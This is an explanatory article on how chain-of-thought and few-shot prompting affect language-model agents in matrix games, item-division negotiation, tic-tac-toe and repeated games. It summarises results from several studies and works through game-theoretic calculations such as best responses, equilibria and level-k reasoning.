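# Chain-of-thought and few-shot prompting for language-model agents in bargaining and strategic games

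## The two prompting methods and what economic theory asks of a player

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting and few-shot prompting change how a large language model answers by changing only the text it receives. In CoT prompting, the user asks the model to write out intermediate reasoning before giving its decision. In few-shot prompting, the user gives the model a few solved examples to imitate, placed before the question. Researchers developed both methods largely on arithmetic, logic and general-knowledge questions that each have one correct answer. They now also apply them to models that haggle over prices, bid in auctions and play simple games. In these settings, the best choice depends on what the other players do.

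A large language model (LLM) is a program that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities. Unlike fine-tuning, which is further training, prompting does not change the weights.

### How a prompt becomes a decision

An LLM agent is a large language model that chooses actions, such as offers, bids or moves, for itself or for a person it represents. The model only produces text, so it needs ordinary code around it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness. The harness builds the prompt, calls the model, processes the answer and repeats the cycle. In a bargaining experiment, it might paste in the rules, the buyer's budget and the seller's last offer, then search the model's reply for a price. Code that calls the model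 several times for one decision, often in separate contexts, and combines the results is usually called scaffolding.

The path from question to choice has three steps, which Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, set out formally. The question *q* goes into a prompt *I(q)*, which wraps it in instructions. The model then produces a response *y* one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It draws each token from a distribution that depends on the prompt and on everything it has already written:

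p(y | I(q)) = p(y₁ | I(q)) × p(y₂ | I(q), y₁) × p(y₃ | I(q), y₁, y₂) × …

Finally, a parser extracts the answer from the text: *a* = extract(*y*). Because the response is a random draw, the same prompt can lead to different moves on different runs, unless the experimenter makes the model always choose the most probable token. If the parser misreads a sound response, that response counts as a mistake.

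The formula also shows how written reasoning can affect a choice. Once the model has written that accepting is worth 30 and walking away is worth 25, those numbers are part of the text on which its final word depends. Without them, the model must reach a decision within the limited computation it spends on a single token. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this limit with a trivia question: which college did the first-born child of George W. Bush's successor attend? Models that must reply in one word commonly answer "Yale", where Bush and one of his daughters went. A model that can write out its reasoning names Obama, then Malia Obama, then Harvard.

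### One question, four prompts

Take the following question about a game:

> You and another player each choose stag or hare without seeing the other's choice. If both choose stag, each gets 4. If both choose hare, each gets 2. If your choices differ, the stag player gets 0 and the hare player gets 3. The other player chooses stag half the time. Which do you choose?

The correct answer is hare, which earns 2.5 on average, compared with 2 for stag. A user can ask a model the question in four ways. "Zero-shot" means the prompt has no solved examples. The example prompts below are shorter than real ones, and a real few-shot prompt would usually have several solved examples.

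| Form | What the user adds to the question | What the model should write |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | After it: "Choice:" | "Hare." |
| Few-shot | Before it: "Top pays 6 against left and 0 against right. Bottom always pays 2. The other player picks left half of the time. Choice: top." After it: "Choice:" | "Hare." |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | After it: "Let's think step by step." | "Stag pays 4 half of the time, so 2 on average. Hare pays 3 or 2, so 2.5. Choice: hare." |
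| Few-shot chain-of-thought | Before it: the same top-or-bottom game, then "Top pays 6 half of the time, so 3 on average. Bottom pays 2. Choice: top." | The same reasoning as in the row above, in the style of the example |

Few-shot prompting is the older of the two methods. Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They typically put 10 to 100 examples in the model's input, as many as would fit, and did not change its weights. The method worked well on translation and trivia but poorly on problems with several steps.

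*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added a line of reasoning between the question and the answer in each of its eight hand-written examples. This more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that became the standard test. The benefit appeared only in models with around 100 billion weights or more. Small models gained nothing because they wrote fluent reasoning that was incoherent.

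Later that year Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that one sentence, "Let's think step by step", could replace the examples. They tested one OpenAI model on GSM8K, and it solved 10.4% of the problems with the bare question and 15.6% with eight question-and-answer examples. With the step-by-step sentence and no examples it solved 40.7%, and with eight examples that showed their reasoning it solved 48.7%. Most of the gain came from the reasoning, as the examples added about five points without it and eight with it.

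Wei and colleagues also tested how the reasoning steps helped. In one variant, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, which gave it extra computation without any content. In another, it gave the answer before the reasoning. Both variants scored about the same as ordinary few-shot prompting, so the steps helped only when they had content and came before the answer.

Chain-of-thought also helps mainly with symbolic, mathematical and logical tasks. Sprague and colleagues collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers and ran their own tests on 14 models. In the papers, chain-of-thought added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with it and 56.1% without. Much of the gain came from carrying out calculations correctly once the model had set them up. In a strategic decision, working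 out an expected payoff is arithmetic, so written steps should help. Forecasting what the other player will do is closer to commonsense questions, on which they helped very little.

### Models that reason without being asked

The 2022 results come from models that tended to answer immediately unless the prompt led them to reason first. Developers have since trained models, called reasoning models, to produce extended reasoning by default before answering.

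Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described in detail how the Chinese company DeepSeek built such a model. For each training question, the model wrote 16 responses. A program rewarded each response for a correct final answer and for keeping to a set format, and it ignored the content of the reasoning. The procedure then compared each reward with those of the other responses to the same question,

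Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards),

and adjusted the weights so that responses with a positive *A* became more probable. Over the course of training, a first version of the model rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its responses grew much longer, although nobody had rewarded length, and it began to check and revise its own work. All of this needs questions whose answers a program can check. A bargaining problem often has no such answer, so skill at mathematics need not carry over to it.

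In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the old instruction still adds on GSM8K, using three small models from 2024. The last column gives each model's best score with human-written worked examples.

| Model | Bare question | With "Let's think step by step" | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
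| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

Adding the sentence raised scores by 2.3 points for each of the two models that already wrote out their steps, and by 14.1 points for Llama. In one problem that Pushkin and colleagues print, Llama stated a wrong answer first, computed the right total along the way, and then went back to the wrong one in its reasoning. Worked examples helped Llama almost as much, but they lowered the other two models' scores, probably because those models had to copy another style and format while solving the problem.

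The effect on this test is even smaller for larger models. Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that the same sentence raised GPT-4.1's score on GSM8K from 86.8% to 87.0% and GPT-4o's from 88.6% to 89.1%. On other tests, GPT-4.1's score fell from 80.3% to 67.7% on multiple-choice algebra and rose from 79.4% to 87.2% on a set of commonsense questions. The algebra result is somewhat suspect because the scoring code looked for the earliest text that fitted the answer format, and a response that works through options A to E may mention several letters before it settles on one.

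That worry has a precedent. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that common scoring scripts for GSM8K took the last number in a response, while models without examples often put their answer in a marked box. Worked examples seemed to improve reasoning partly because they led the model to finish in a form the script could read. With a corrected script, worked examples no longer beat a plain step-by-step instruction in recent strong models, though they still helped older or very small ones, such as LLaMA2-7B. In one test, replacing half of the text in the examples with "XXX" had little effect on the largest model's accuracy.

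The evidence on whether examples help reasoning models is mixed. Guo and colleagues reported that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the performance of DeepSeek-R1, and they advised users to describe the problem directly. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) argues that examples improve such models and reduce overthinking. Elaborate instructions also seem to help less on newer models. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) found that a heavily constrained prompt beat plain chain-of-thought by 4% on GPT-4o but lost to it on GPT-5.

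Neither Pushkin and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues tested a reasoning model like DeepSeek-R1. Such a model presumably gains even less from being asked to reason, since it would reason anyway. Removing the instruction removes most of an older model's reasoning, but a reasoning model still reasons without it, so a small difference between its results under the two prompts does not show that reasoning is useless.

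All of these scores come from questions with an answer key. For games, the nearest thing to an answer key comes from economic theory.

### Best responses, equilibria and the stag hunt

In economics, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and payoffs. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, and in experiments it is usually money or points. A strategy is a complete plan for playing the game, which in a one-shot game is an action or a random choice between actions.

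A player's best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what the player believes others will do. A dominant strategy is an action that is best whatever the others do, so a player who has one can ignore beliefs about them. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so no player gains by changing only their own.

The game in the question above is a stag hunt. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the row player.

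| | Other plays stag | Other plays hare |
|---|---|---|
| You play stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| You play hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other player chooses stag. Stag then has an expected payoff of 4*p*, and hare has 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Stag is better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, or *p* > 2/3. At *p* = 0.5, the figure in the prompt, hare's expected payoff is half a point higher.

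Without the sentence saying that the other player chooses stag half of the time, the question no longer has a single right answer. Both players hunting stag is an equilibrium, because a player who switched to hare would get 3 instead of 4. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, because a player who switched to stag would get 0 instead of 2. The first is better for both players. There is a third equilibrium, in which each player picks stag with probability exactly 2/3, but the slightest change in a player's belief about the other would lead that player to abandon it. The best choice depends on whether *p* is above 2/3, which the player has to judge because theory doesn't settle it. A model can do all the algebra correctly and still choose badly because it started from a poor guess about its partner.

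Small changes to the game remove the difficulty. If a hare hunter whose partner goes for the stag gets 5 instead of 3, hare becomes a dominant strategy. It beats stag 5 to 4 when the partner hunts stag and 2 to 0 when the partner hunts hare. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose hare and get 2 each, although both could have had 4 by choosing stag.

In another version, the original payoffs stay the same, but one player moves first and the other sees that move. Economists solve such games by backward induction: they work out the best action at the last move, then step back one move at a time. If the first player picks stag, the second gets 4 from stag and 3 from hare, so picks stag. If the first player picks hare, the second gets 2 from hare and 0 from stag, so picks hare. The first player therefore gets 4 from stag and 2 from hare, and picks stag. This argument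 assumes that the second player can work out their own best action and that the first player counts on them to do so.

Real players often stop reasoning well before they reach equilibrium, and level-k reasoning classifies them by how many steps they take in predicting what others will do. A level-0 player makes no prediction and may choose at random. A level-1 player gives the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on. In the standard example, everybody names a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins. Random guesses average 50, so a level-1 player names about 33 and a level-2 player about 22. The only equilibrium is for everyone to name zero.

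In the stag hunt, extra steps of reasoning achieve much less. If level 0 picks at random, *p* is 0.5 and level 1 plays hare. The best response to hare is hare, so level 2 and every level above it also play hare. If level 0 instead leans toward stag, with *p* above 2/3, every higher level plays stag. The assumption about level 0 determines the outcome, however many steps follow. In this game, then, prompting a model to "think about who you are playing" bears on its answer, while prompting it to "think more carefully" does not.

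### Three yardsticks for a good decision

Studies of LLM agents in games report that a prompt made play better, more rational or more realistic, and these words can refer to three measurements. The first is how close play comes to the theoretical benchmark, which is the action or outcome an economic model predicts for players who maximise their stated payoffs. The second is how closely play matches records of people playing the same game. The third is the payoff the agent earned.

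In the guessing game, the equilibrium guess, the typical human guess and the winning guess are all different. Suppose a large group guesses 36 on average, a realistic figure for first-time players. The equilibrium is zero, the typical human guess is around 36, and the winning guess is 24, two thirds of the average. Now suppose an agent also guesses 36, but lowers its guess when instructed to reason about what rational players would do. The lower it guesses, the closer it gets to the equilibrium and the less it resembles the people in the group. Its chance of winning rises until its guess reaches 24 and then falls, and if it guesses zero it will lose to anyone who guessed 20.

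Payoffs can also fall when a prompt works on every player. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the hunt, two agents that overlook the dominant strategy and cooperate get 4 each. If chain-of-thought prompting leads both to play the dominant strategy, as theory recommends, they get 2 each. If only one does, it gets 5. Earnings are therefore hard to interpret without knowing who the opponent was and whether it received the same prompt.

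The examples in a few-shot prompt push a model toward whichever standard their writer had in mind. Solved equilibria move its play toward the theoretical benchmark, while transcripts of human play should make it act more like people, including where people forgo money. Which set is better depends on the purpose. A researcher who uses models as stand-ins for experimental subjects wants them to play like people, so a model that plays the equilibrium perfectly does not serve that purpose. Someone who sends an agent to negotiate a contract cares about its payoff against the counterparties it will actually face.

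Equilibrium theory sometimes can't determine whether a single choice is correct. In the one-shot stag hunt, each action is part of an equilibrium, so neither counts as a departure from theory. To grade a move, a researcher must elicit the agent's belief about the other player, or fix that belief in the prompt, and then check whether the move was a best response to it.

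## Worked reasoning examples in matrix games and item division

Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman (2023), in *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models*, had a language model play simple games and told it in the prompt that its opponent picks the action with the highest average payoff, without considering the other player. This gave every game a correct move. With two worked examples in the prompt, the model found that move in all 35 simultaneous games, compared with 10 of 35 without examples. This was the strongest early result for few-shot chain-of-thought in strategic games, but what it shows depends largely on what the examples contained.

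### A program that writes the examples

Wei and colleagues wrote their chain-of-thought examples by hand, whereas Gandhi and colleagues built a program they call a prompt compiler, which prints solutions to small games in English. Each solution lists the outcomes that can follow an action (search) and gives each outcome a numerical value for the player concerned (value assignment). If something is hidden, the program adds a belief about it.

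The players are Gopher, whose part the model takes, and Bob. When nothing is hidden, the printed solution runs as follows:

1. For each of Bob's actions, list the possible outcomes and average Bob's payoffs.
2. Conclude that Bob will take the action with the higher average.
3. For each of Gopher's actions, look up what Gopher gets against that move.
4. Choose the action that pays Gopher more.

One of the test games is a lopsided version of matching pennies. Gopher's payoff comes first in each cell.

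| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher plays top | 1, 3 | 4, 2 |
| Gopher plays bottom | 3, 1 | 0, 4 |

Left gives Bob 3 or 1, an average of 2. Right gives him 2 or 4, an average of 3, so he plays right. When Bob plays right, Gopher gets 4 from top and 0 from bottom, so the answer is top.

The two games in the prompt were easier than this one. In the first, the eight payoffs ran from 8 down to 1. The second included ties to show the model what to do when Bob has no preference. By the usual count, Bob is a level-1 player, because averaging over Gopher's actions amounts to a best response to random play, and Gopher is therefore level 2. Gandhi and colleagues instead call Bob level 0.

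In some games the world is in one of several states. Bob can see which one, but Gopher sees only Bob's action. In these games the program first works out Bob's payoff from that action in each state, then concludes that the world is in the state where the payoff is highest. This is slightly wrong as a general rule, because Bob might not have chosen that action in that state. Suppose the action gives him 5 in one state, where he could have had 9, and 3 in a second state, where the alternative would have given him nothing. His choice suggests the second state, but the rule selects the first.

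### Results in matrix games

Gandhi and colleagues ran their main tests on code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model for writing computer code, and had it always choose the most probable token. They used seven well-known games, including the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt, each with five sets of payoffs. The prompt listed the outcomes without naming the game. In the sequential versions, one player, Gopher, moves first and the other, Bob, sees the move. The two-stage games combine a simultaneous game with a sequential one.

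| Prompt | Simultaneous | Sequential | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 10/35 | 21/35 | 9/30 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 17/35 | 19/35 | 11/30 |
| Two examples, answers only | 13/35 | 25/35 | 8/30 |
| Two examples with structured reasoning | 35/35 | 35/35 | 27/30 |
| The same, without the search steps | 23/35 | 26/35 | 15/30 |
| The same, without the value steps | 31/35 | 24/35 | 14/30 |

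The last two rows show that the model needed both kinds of step in the two-stage games, where removing either one led to about twelve fewer correct answers out of 27. In the simple games, either kind alone was enough for a decent score.

A score of 10 out of 35 is strangely low for a choice between two actions, since random guessing would get about 17. The answer key may partly explain it. In the seven payoff tables that Gandhi and colleagues print, the procedure picks the second-listed action five times and the first-listed action once, with a tie in the stag hunt. If the other payoff sets follow the same pattern, a model that always named the second action would score between 25 and 30, and one that always named the first would score between 5 and 10. A small model, text-curie-001, scored 27 with both answer-only and structured examples. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect a tendency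 to name one option rather than bad reasoning. That tendency could not produce a perfect score, though, and the structured examples also raised the score of a stronger text model, text-davinci-003, from 23 to 35.

Tests that differed from the examples give better evidence that the model learned something general. In one set, the examples still showed players maximising their own payoffs, but an added instruction gave the players other goals. The model got all 35 games right when Bob was trying to help Gopher, when Gopher was trying to help Bob, and when both wanted the largest total payoff. It got 33 right when each player wanted to maximise the difference between their own payoff and the other's. Without examples, the model did worst when Gopher was trying to help Bob, getting 1 of 35 games right. With answer-only examples, it got 15 right.

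Gandhi and colleagues also tested larger games, with up to six actions per player or up to five players, using the same two 2×2 examples. On games with three or four actions per player, the model answered 28 of 30 correctly with the structured examples and 13 with answer-only examples. Accuracy then fell as the games grew, mainly because the list of outcomes no longer fitted in the model's context window. The researchers therefore let the model write requests such as "search(Bob, Gopher, max, b1)". Code sent each request to a fresh call of the model, which worked out that one action's value, and a calculator did the averaging and comparing. The model solved all of the larger games this way, but the result depended on the added code and calculator as well as the prompt.

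The tests with hidden states were much smaller. The model was right in 14 out of 15 games with the belief steps and 7 out of 15 without them. In another set, where Bob announced his move beforehand and might be lying, the belief steps raised the score from 33 out of 50 to 50 out of 50.

### Dividing books, hats and balls

Matrix games have few actions and no conversation. Gandhi and colleagues used Deal or No Deal, a research task closer to a real negotiation, in which two players divide a few books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, and the full set is worth 10 points to each of them. If they fail to agree, they get nothing.

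No program could write these examples, so an expert player negotiated with another person and then annotated seven of the games with reasoning. One game has one book, four hats and one ball, worth 4, 1 and 2 points each to the expert. The partner opens by asking for three hats and the ball. In the annotations, the expert records the share of each item that the partner wants, which is 0 for books, 0.75 for hats and 1 for balls, and uses these shares as a rough guide to the partner's values. The expert then asks for the book and all the hats, worth 8 points. The partner next asks for two hats and the ball, and adding these shares to the earlier ones gives totals of 0, 1.25 and 2. The expert gives up one hat, asks for the book and the other three hats, and settles for 7 points.

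Eleven people each played three games against each of three agents. The agent with the full examples earned 7.6 points on average, compared with 6.7 for an agent whose examples left out beliefs about the partner and 4.8 for one with plain few-shot examples and no reasoning. The human partners also scored slightly higher with the full agent (6.30 points against 6.21) and rated it as more reasonable and less aggressive. This result is more useful for building a negotiating agent than the matrix-game results because the partners were real people rather than the simple Bob. But 33 games per agent is a small sample for judging a gap of 0.9 points, and all seven examples reflect one person's style.

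In a second test, the model knew both players' values and acted as a broker. It had to propose a division, work out what each side would get, and revise the proposal twice. Given five examples and tested on 100 new cases, it proposed deals that missed the most equal division possible by an average of 0.96 points. The average was 2.20 points without the revision steps and 4.08 for random deals.

The one broker example that Gandhi and colleagues print ends with a mistake. The best division identified in the reasoning is worth 5 points to one side and 6 to the other, but the final line contains a different proposal, worth 7 and 0. The model still did well, which fits with Cheng and colleagues' test of partly blanked-out examples. The sequence of proposing, checking and revising may matter more than whether each example is correct.

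### What the perfect scores measure

A program that can print the solution to a 2×2 game can also solve the game. The 35 out of 35 therefore shows that code-davinci-002 could follow a procedure after reading it twice and apply it to new payoffs and goals, but not that it would have come up with the procedure itself. The comparison with "Let's think step by step" makes this clear, because that prompt also gave the model room to reason, but the model performed only at chance level in the simultaneous games.

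The procedure can also fail when its assumption about Bob is wrong. In the lopsided matching pennies game, Gopher plays top because it expects Bob to play right. If Bob anticipates this, he plays left instead, which gives him 3 rather than 2 and leaves Gopher with 1. Gandhi and colleagues tested an opponent who thinks one step further. The original reasoning was still right in 28 of 35 games, because the extra step changes nothing in most of them. Adding a second round of reasoning in the same prompt raised the score to 34, and putting it in a separate call raised it to 35.

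No number of extra rounds settles this particular game. If Bob plays left, Gopher wants bottom; if Gopher plays bottom, Bob wants right; and against right, Gopher wants top again. The only Nash equilibrium is in random play. Let *p* be the probability that Gopher plays top. Bob's expected payoffs are

left: 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*
right: 2*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 2*p*

They are equal at *p* = 3/4, and the same calculation from Gopher's side gives a probability of 2/3 that Bob plays left. An agent that always answers "top" scores full marks against a simple Bob, but a clever Bob can easily exploit it. Gandhi and colleagues say that they "did not focus on finding equilibria".

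Gopher's 3/4 comes entirely from Bob's payoffs. If Gopher's prize of 4 doubled, Gopher's equilibrium play would stay the same and Bob's would change. Most people find this counterintuitive, and current models don't play this way. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) varied such a prize for six models, including Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and versions of Haiku and Gemini. When they reasoned first, all six responded to their own prize, with slopes between 0.33 and 0.36 where equilibrium predicts zero. Today's models can surely do the algebra above, so the more likely problem is that they do the wrong calculation.

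Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, object to the 2023 result on different grounds, arguing that success on famous games is mostly recall because textbooks have printed the answers thousands of times. They generated random games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and asked Qwen3.5-9B for probabilities over both players' actions. An answer counted as correct if the players had little to gain by deviating from it. Without examples, the model succeeded on 34% of 2×2 games and 18% of 3×3 games. With three solved examples, those rates fell to 10% and 2%.

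Recall is a poor explanation for what Gandhi and colleagues found. Their prompts never named the games, and the same model went from 10 correct answers to 35 on the same games when given worked examples. If it had been remembering answers, it should have remembered them without the examples. Nie and colleagues describe the earlier study as scoring equilibrium play, but it scored replies to a simple opponent. Their own test required the model to reply with only numbers, which left no room for written reasoning. That makes it closer to the answer-only examples of 2023, which didn't help much either. Nie and colleagues do show that solved examples can make a fairly recent model worse at finding equilibria.

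The remaining problem is that code-davinci-002 is long obsolete. It needed examples partly because it had not been trained to reason before answering. A current reasoning model would probably work out Bob's averages from only the sentence that describes him, so the jump from 10 to 35 is unlikely to recur.

### Workflows that search for an equilibrium

If the benefit came from the procedure, instructions that spell out a better procedure might work as well as examples. Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Game-theoretic LLM* with workflows that lead a model through a calculation step by step, without assuming a simple opponent. In a simultaneous game, the model finds each player's best reply to each of the other's actions, then looks for a pair of actions that are best replies to each other. In a sequential game, it uses backward induction.

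Hua and colleagues compared the workflows with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting in ten games, with ten trials of each. On average across the games, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached a Nash equilibrium 48% of the time without the workflow and 76% with it. GPT-4o went from 33% to 75%, and Claude 3 Opus from 59% to 71%. (The published averages for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o are a little lower.) OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, went only from 78% to 81%, and its rate fell from 70% to 30% in a game between two competing firms.

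The workflow helped most in the stag hunt, where all four models always hunted the stag together, compared with at most 40% of trials without the workflow. It helped little in the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. That game has two equilibria, each favoring a different player, and finding both doesn't settle which one to choose.

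In a game about two countries, Opus failed at the last step of the calculation. The first country can back down and get 0, or escalate, in which case the second country's best reply leaves the first with −1. Opus correctly listed the possible payoffs from escalating as 1 and −1, but it treated the second country's reply as a matter of luck, judged escalating better than 0, and escalated.

Hua and colleagues also wrote a workflow for Deal or No Deal. The agent keeps a list of the values its partner might place on the items. It proposes the split that is best for itself among those that could be envy-free, meaning neither side would rather have the other's share. It revises the list after each refusal. They tested the workflow on 44 difficult cases, in which the two sides wanted much the same items. The same model played both sides.

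| Model | Agreements without workflow | Agreements with workflow | Combined points without | Combined points with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 100% | 11.11 | 12.11 |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 100% | 7.14 | 12.18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 48% | 100% | 5.70 | 12.31 |

With the workflow, all three models came close to the best possible combined score of 12.48, and the model that had been worst without it became the best.

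When Hua and colleagues gave the workflow to only one agent, trying each model in both seats, the agent without it earned more in all six pairings. With GPT-4o, for example, the first player earned 3.66 points with the workflow, while its unguided partner earned 6.18. The workflow makes an agent look for fair splits, and a partner without it can exploit this. Using the workflow can still be the better choice. When neither GPT-4o agent used it, the first player earned only 2.80 points, because the two so often failed to agree.

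Hua and colleagues conclude that Sonnet's choice of whether to use the workflow is a prisoner's dilemma, because both players would gain if both used it, but each does better by dropping it. This conclusion seems to rest on an error in their payoff matrix, which lists 5.07 points for the second player when it uses the workflow against an unguided partner. Their results table lists 5.70, and only that figure fits the combined score printed beside it. With the corrected figure, the second player does slightly better using the workflow than dropping it (5.70 versus 5.57), though the first player still does better without it. Differences this small over 44 games could easily be noise.

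Training may be a better way to get an agent to reason about its partner. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a small model with 4 billion weights infer what the other side wants, act, and then predict the reply. They tested this routine on six tasks, including Deal or No Deal, and it helped only when they trained the model on the written reasoning. Skill at predicting the other side's next action correlated with better results, but skill at inferring its preferences did not. This fits poorly with the 2023 result, where beliefs about preferences seemed to add 0.9 points, though the models and set-ups differ a lot. After training, the small model averaged 0.627, slightly above GPT-5.2's 0.613.

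### Choosing examples by the model's uncertainty

Gandhi and colleagues gave the model the same two examples for every game. A newer idea is to give it more help on the decisions it finds hard. Banfi and Gamage (2026), in *LLMs for Game Theory*, measured how unsure a model was by its entropy, a number that is low when one token is much more probable than the rest and high when many are about equally likely:

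H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of each possible next token, and they averaged H over the tokens of the response. The number of examples was then

k = min(k_max, k₀ + αH), rounded up,

so a confident model got about k₀ examples and an unsure one got more, up to a limit. Each example was a similar tic-tac-toe position with its best move. High entropy also made the model try several lines of reasoning instead of one.

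They tested this with LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, over 100 games, counting a win as +1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. Without examples or reasoning, the average result was −11.6%. Choosing the examples by entropy raised it to −2.8%, and branching the reasoning by entropy, without examples, raised it to −4.1%. Combining the two gave +9.5% with 48 model calls per game. Exploring a full tree of possible moves with the same examples gave +9.8% but took 188 calls. Moves tended to be worse where entropy was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.47 between entropy and move quality across 500 positions.

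These figures have several limitations. The examples came from a database holding about a fifth of all board positions with their best moves, so the exact answer was sometimes in the prompt. The opponent's strength is also unclear, because the printed formula gives the highest probability to moves near the bottom of its ranking. The average of 100 games scored this way can only be a whole percentage, so a result like −11.6% must involve further averaging that Banfi and Gamage don't describe. They also point out that stronger models may not need the method.

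In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026), nine newer models each played 100 games of tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, where a draw is the best possible result. Gemini 3.1 Pro drew all 100 without any examples, and GPT-5.4 drew 96.

Rada and Lisý gave a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, a store of examples from its own games. When the store recorded only whether each move came from a won or lost game, the model drew 81.8% of the time. When they had the model comment on each of its moves, so that a good move in a lost game counted as good, it drew 82.6%. Turning those comments into a short list of general rules raised the rate to 86.8%.

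In Connect Four, a harder game, the three strongest models in the study (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2) lost all ten of their games against a search program of moderate strength. Rada and Lisý did not try the examples and rules on Connect Four.

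## Predicting the other player first in repeated games

Gandhi and colleagues told their model how its opponent made choices. In a repeated game, each player can learn this from the other's earlier moves. Each player also has more to consider, because a move made now can change what the other does later.

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 could predict its partner's next move but didn't act on that prediction when choosing its own. Asking it to predict the partner's move before choosing largely fixed this. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) named the method social chain-of-thought and tested it with human partners in an extended version of the paper, published under the same title in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

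### A partner who takes turns

The failure appeared in the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players choose where to spend an evening together. GPT-4's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Partner picks football | Partner picks ballet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 picks football | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| GPT-4 picks ballet | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

People who play this game repeatedly often settle into taking turns. Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds with a program that alternated between the two events, starting with GPT-4's favorite, football. The prompt used the letters F and J in place of the events. GPT-4 chose the letter for football every time, so it met its partner in only five rounds. It earned 50 points and its partner earned 35. Each would have earned 85 if GPT-4 had taken turns too. Changing the letters, their order, the units or the cover story made no difference.

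GPT-4 could detect the pattern, though. When asked to predict the partner's next move, it was right from round 5 onward, or from round 3 if it was shown the same game as an outside observer.

Social chain-of-thought uses this ability. GPT-4 is first prompted to predict its partner's choice, then to make its own with that prediction in the prompt. With this method, it began taking turns in round 5 (round 6 in the 2023 version). Assuming it picked football until then, it earned 71 points instead of 50. The ordinary prompt allowed only a one-token answer, so this comparison doesn't show whether predicting the partner's choice helped more than any other written reasoning would have.

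In the experiment with people, 195 participants recruited online played ten rounds of the battle of the sexes and ten of the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers told them that the other player might be a person or a machine, but everyone played GPT-4, with either the ordinary prompt or social chain-of-thought. In the battle of the sexes, people scored higher with the socially prompted version, by 0.74 on a standardized scale (95% interval 0.32 to 1.15), and the two players picked the same option more often. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but people's scores did not clearly change (0.10, interval −0.31 to 0.51). People also more often thought the socially prompted version was human. The size of this last effect is uncertain because the estimate, 0.54, falls outside the published interval of 0.05 to 0.42.

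Predicting the other player's move had less room to improve play in the prisoner's dilemma. Both players knew that the game would last ten rounds, so backward induction from the last round leads to defection in every round. GPT-4 already played much like this, defecting for the rest of the game after a single defection by its partner, even when the prompt said that the partner would cooperate from then on. This is correct by the theoretical benchmark, although both players would have earned more by cooperating. When the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 returned to cooperation in round 3.

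### What one predicted move can achieve

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, works out mathematically when predicting first should help. One theorem, on social chain-of-thought, assumes that every player predicts the others' next move and picks one definite best response to it, and that everyone's predictions become accurate as the game goes on. Then from some round onward, the players' moves form a Nash equilibrium of the single round, because once all the predictions are right, each player is giving a best response to what the others actually do.

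An equilibrium of a repeated game can consist of different single-round equilibria in different rounds. Taking turns in the battle of the sexes is therefore an equilibrium of the repeated game, because meeting at football and meeting at ballet are both equilibria of the single round.

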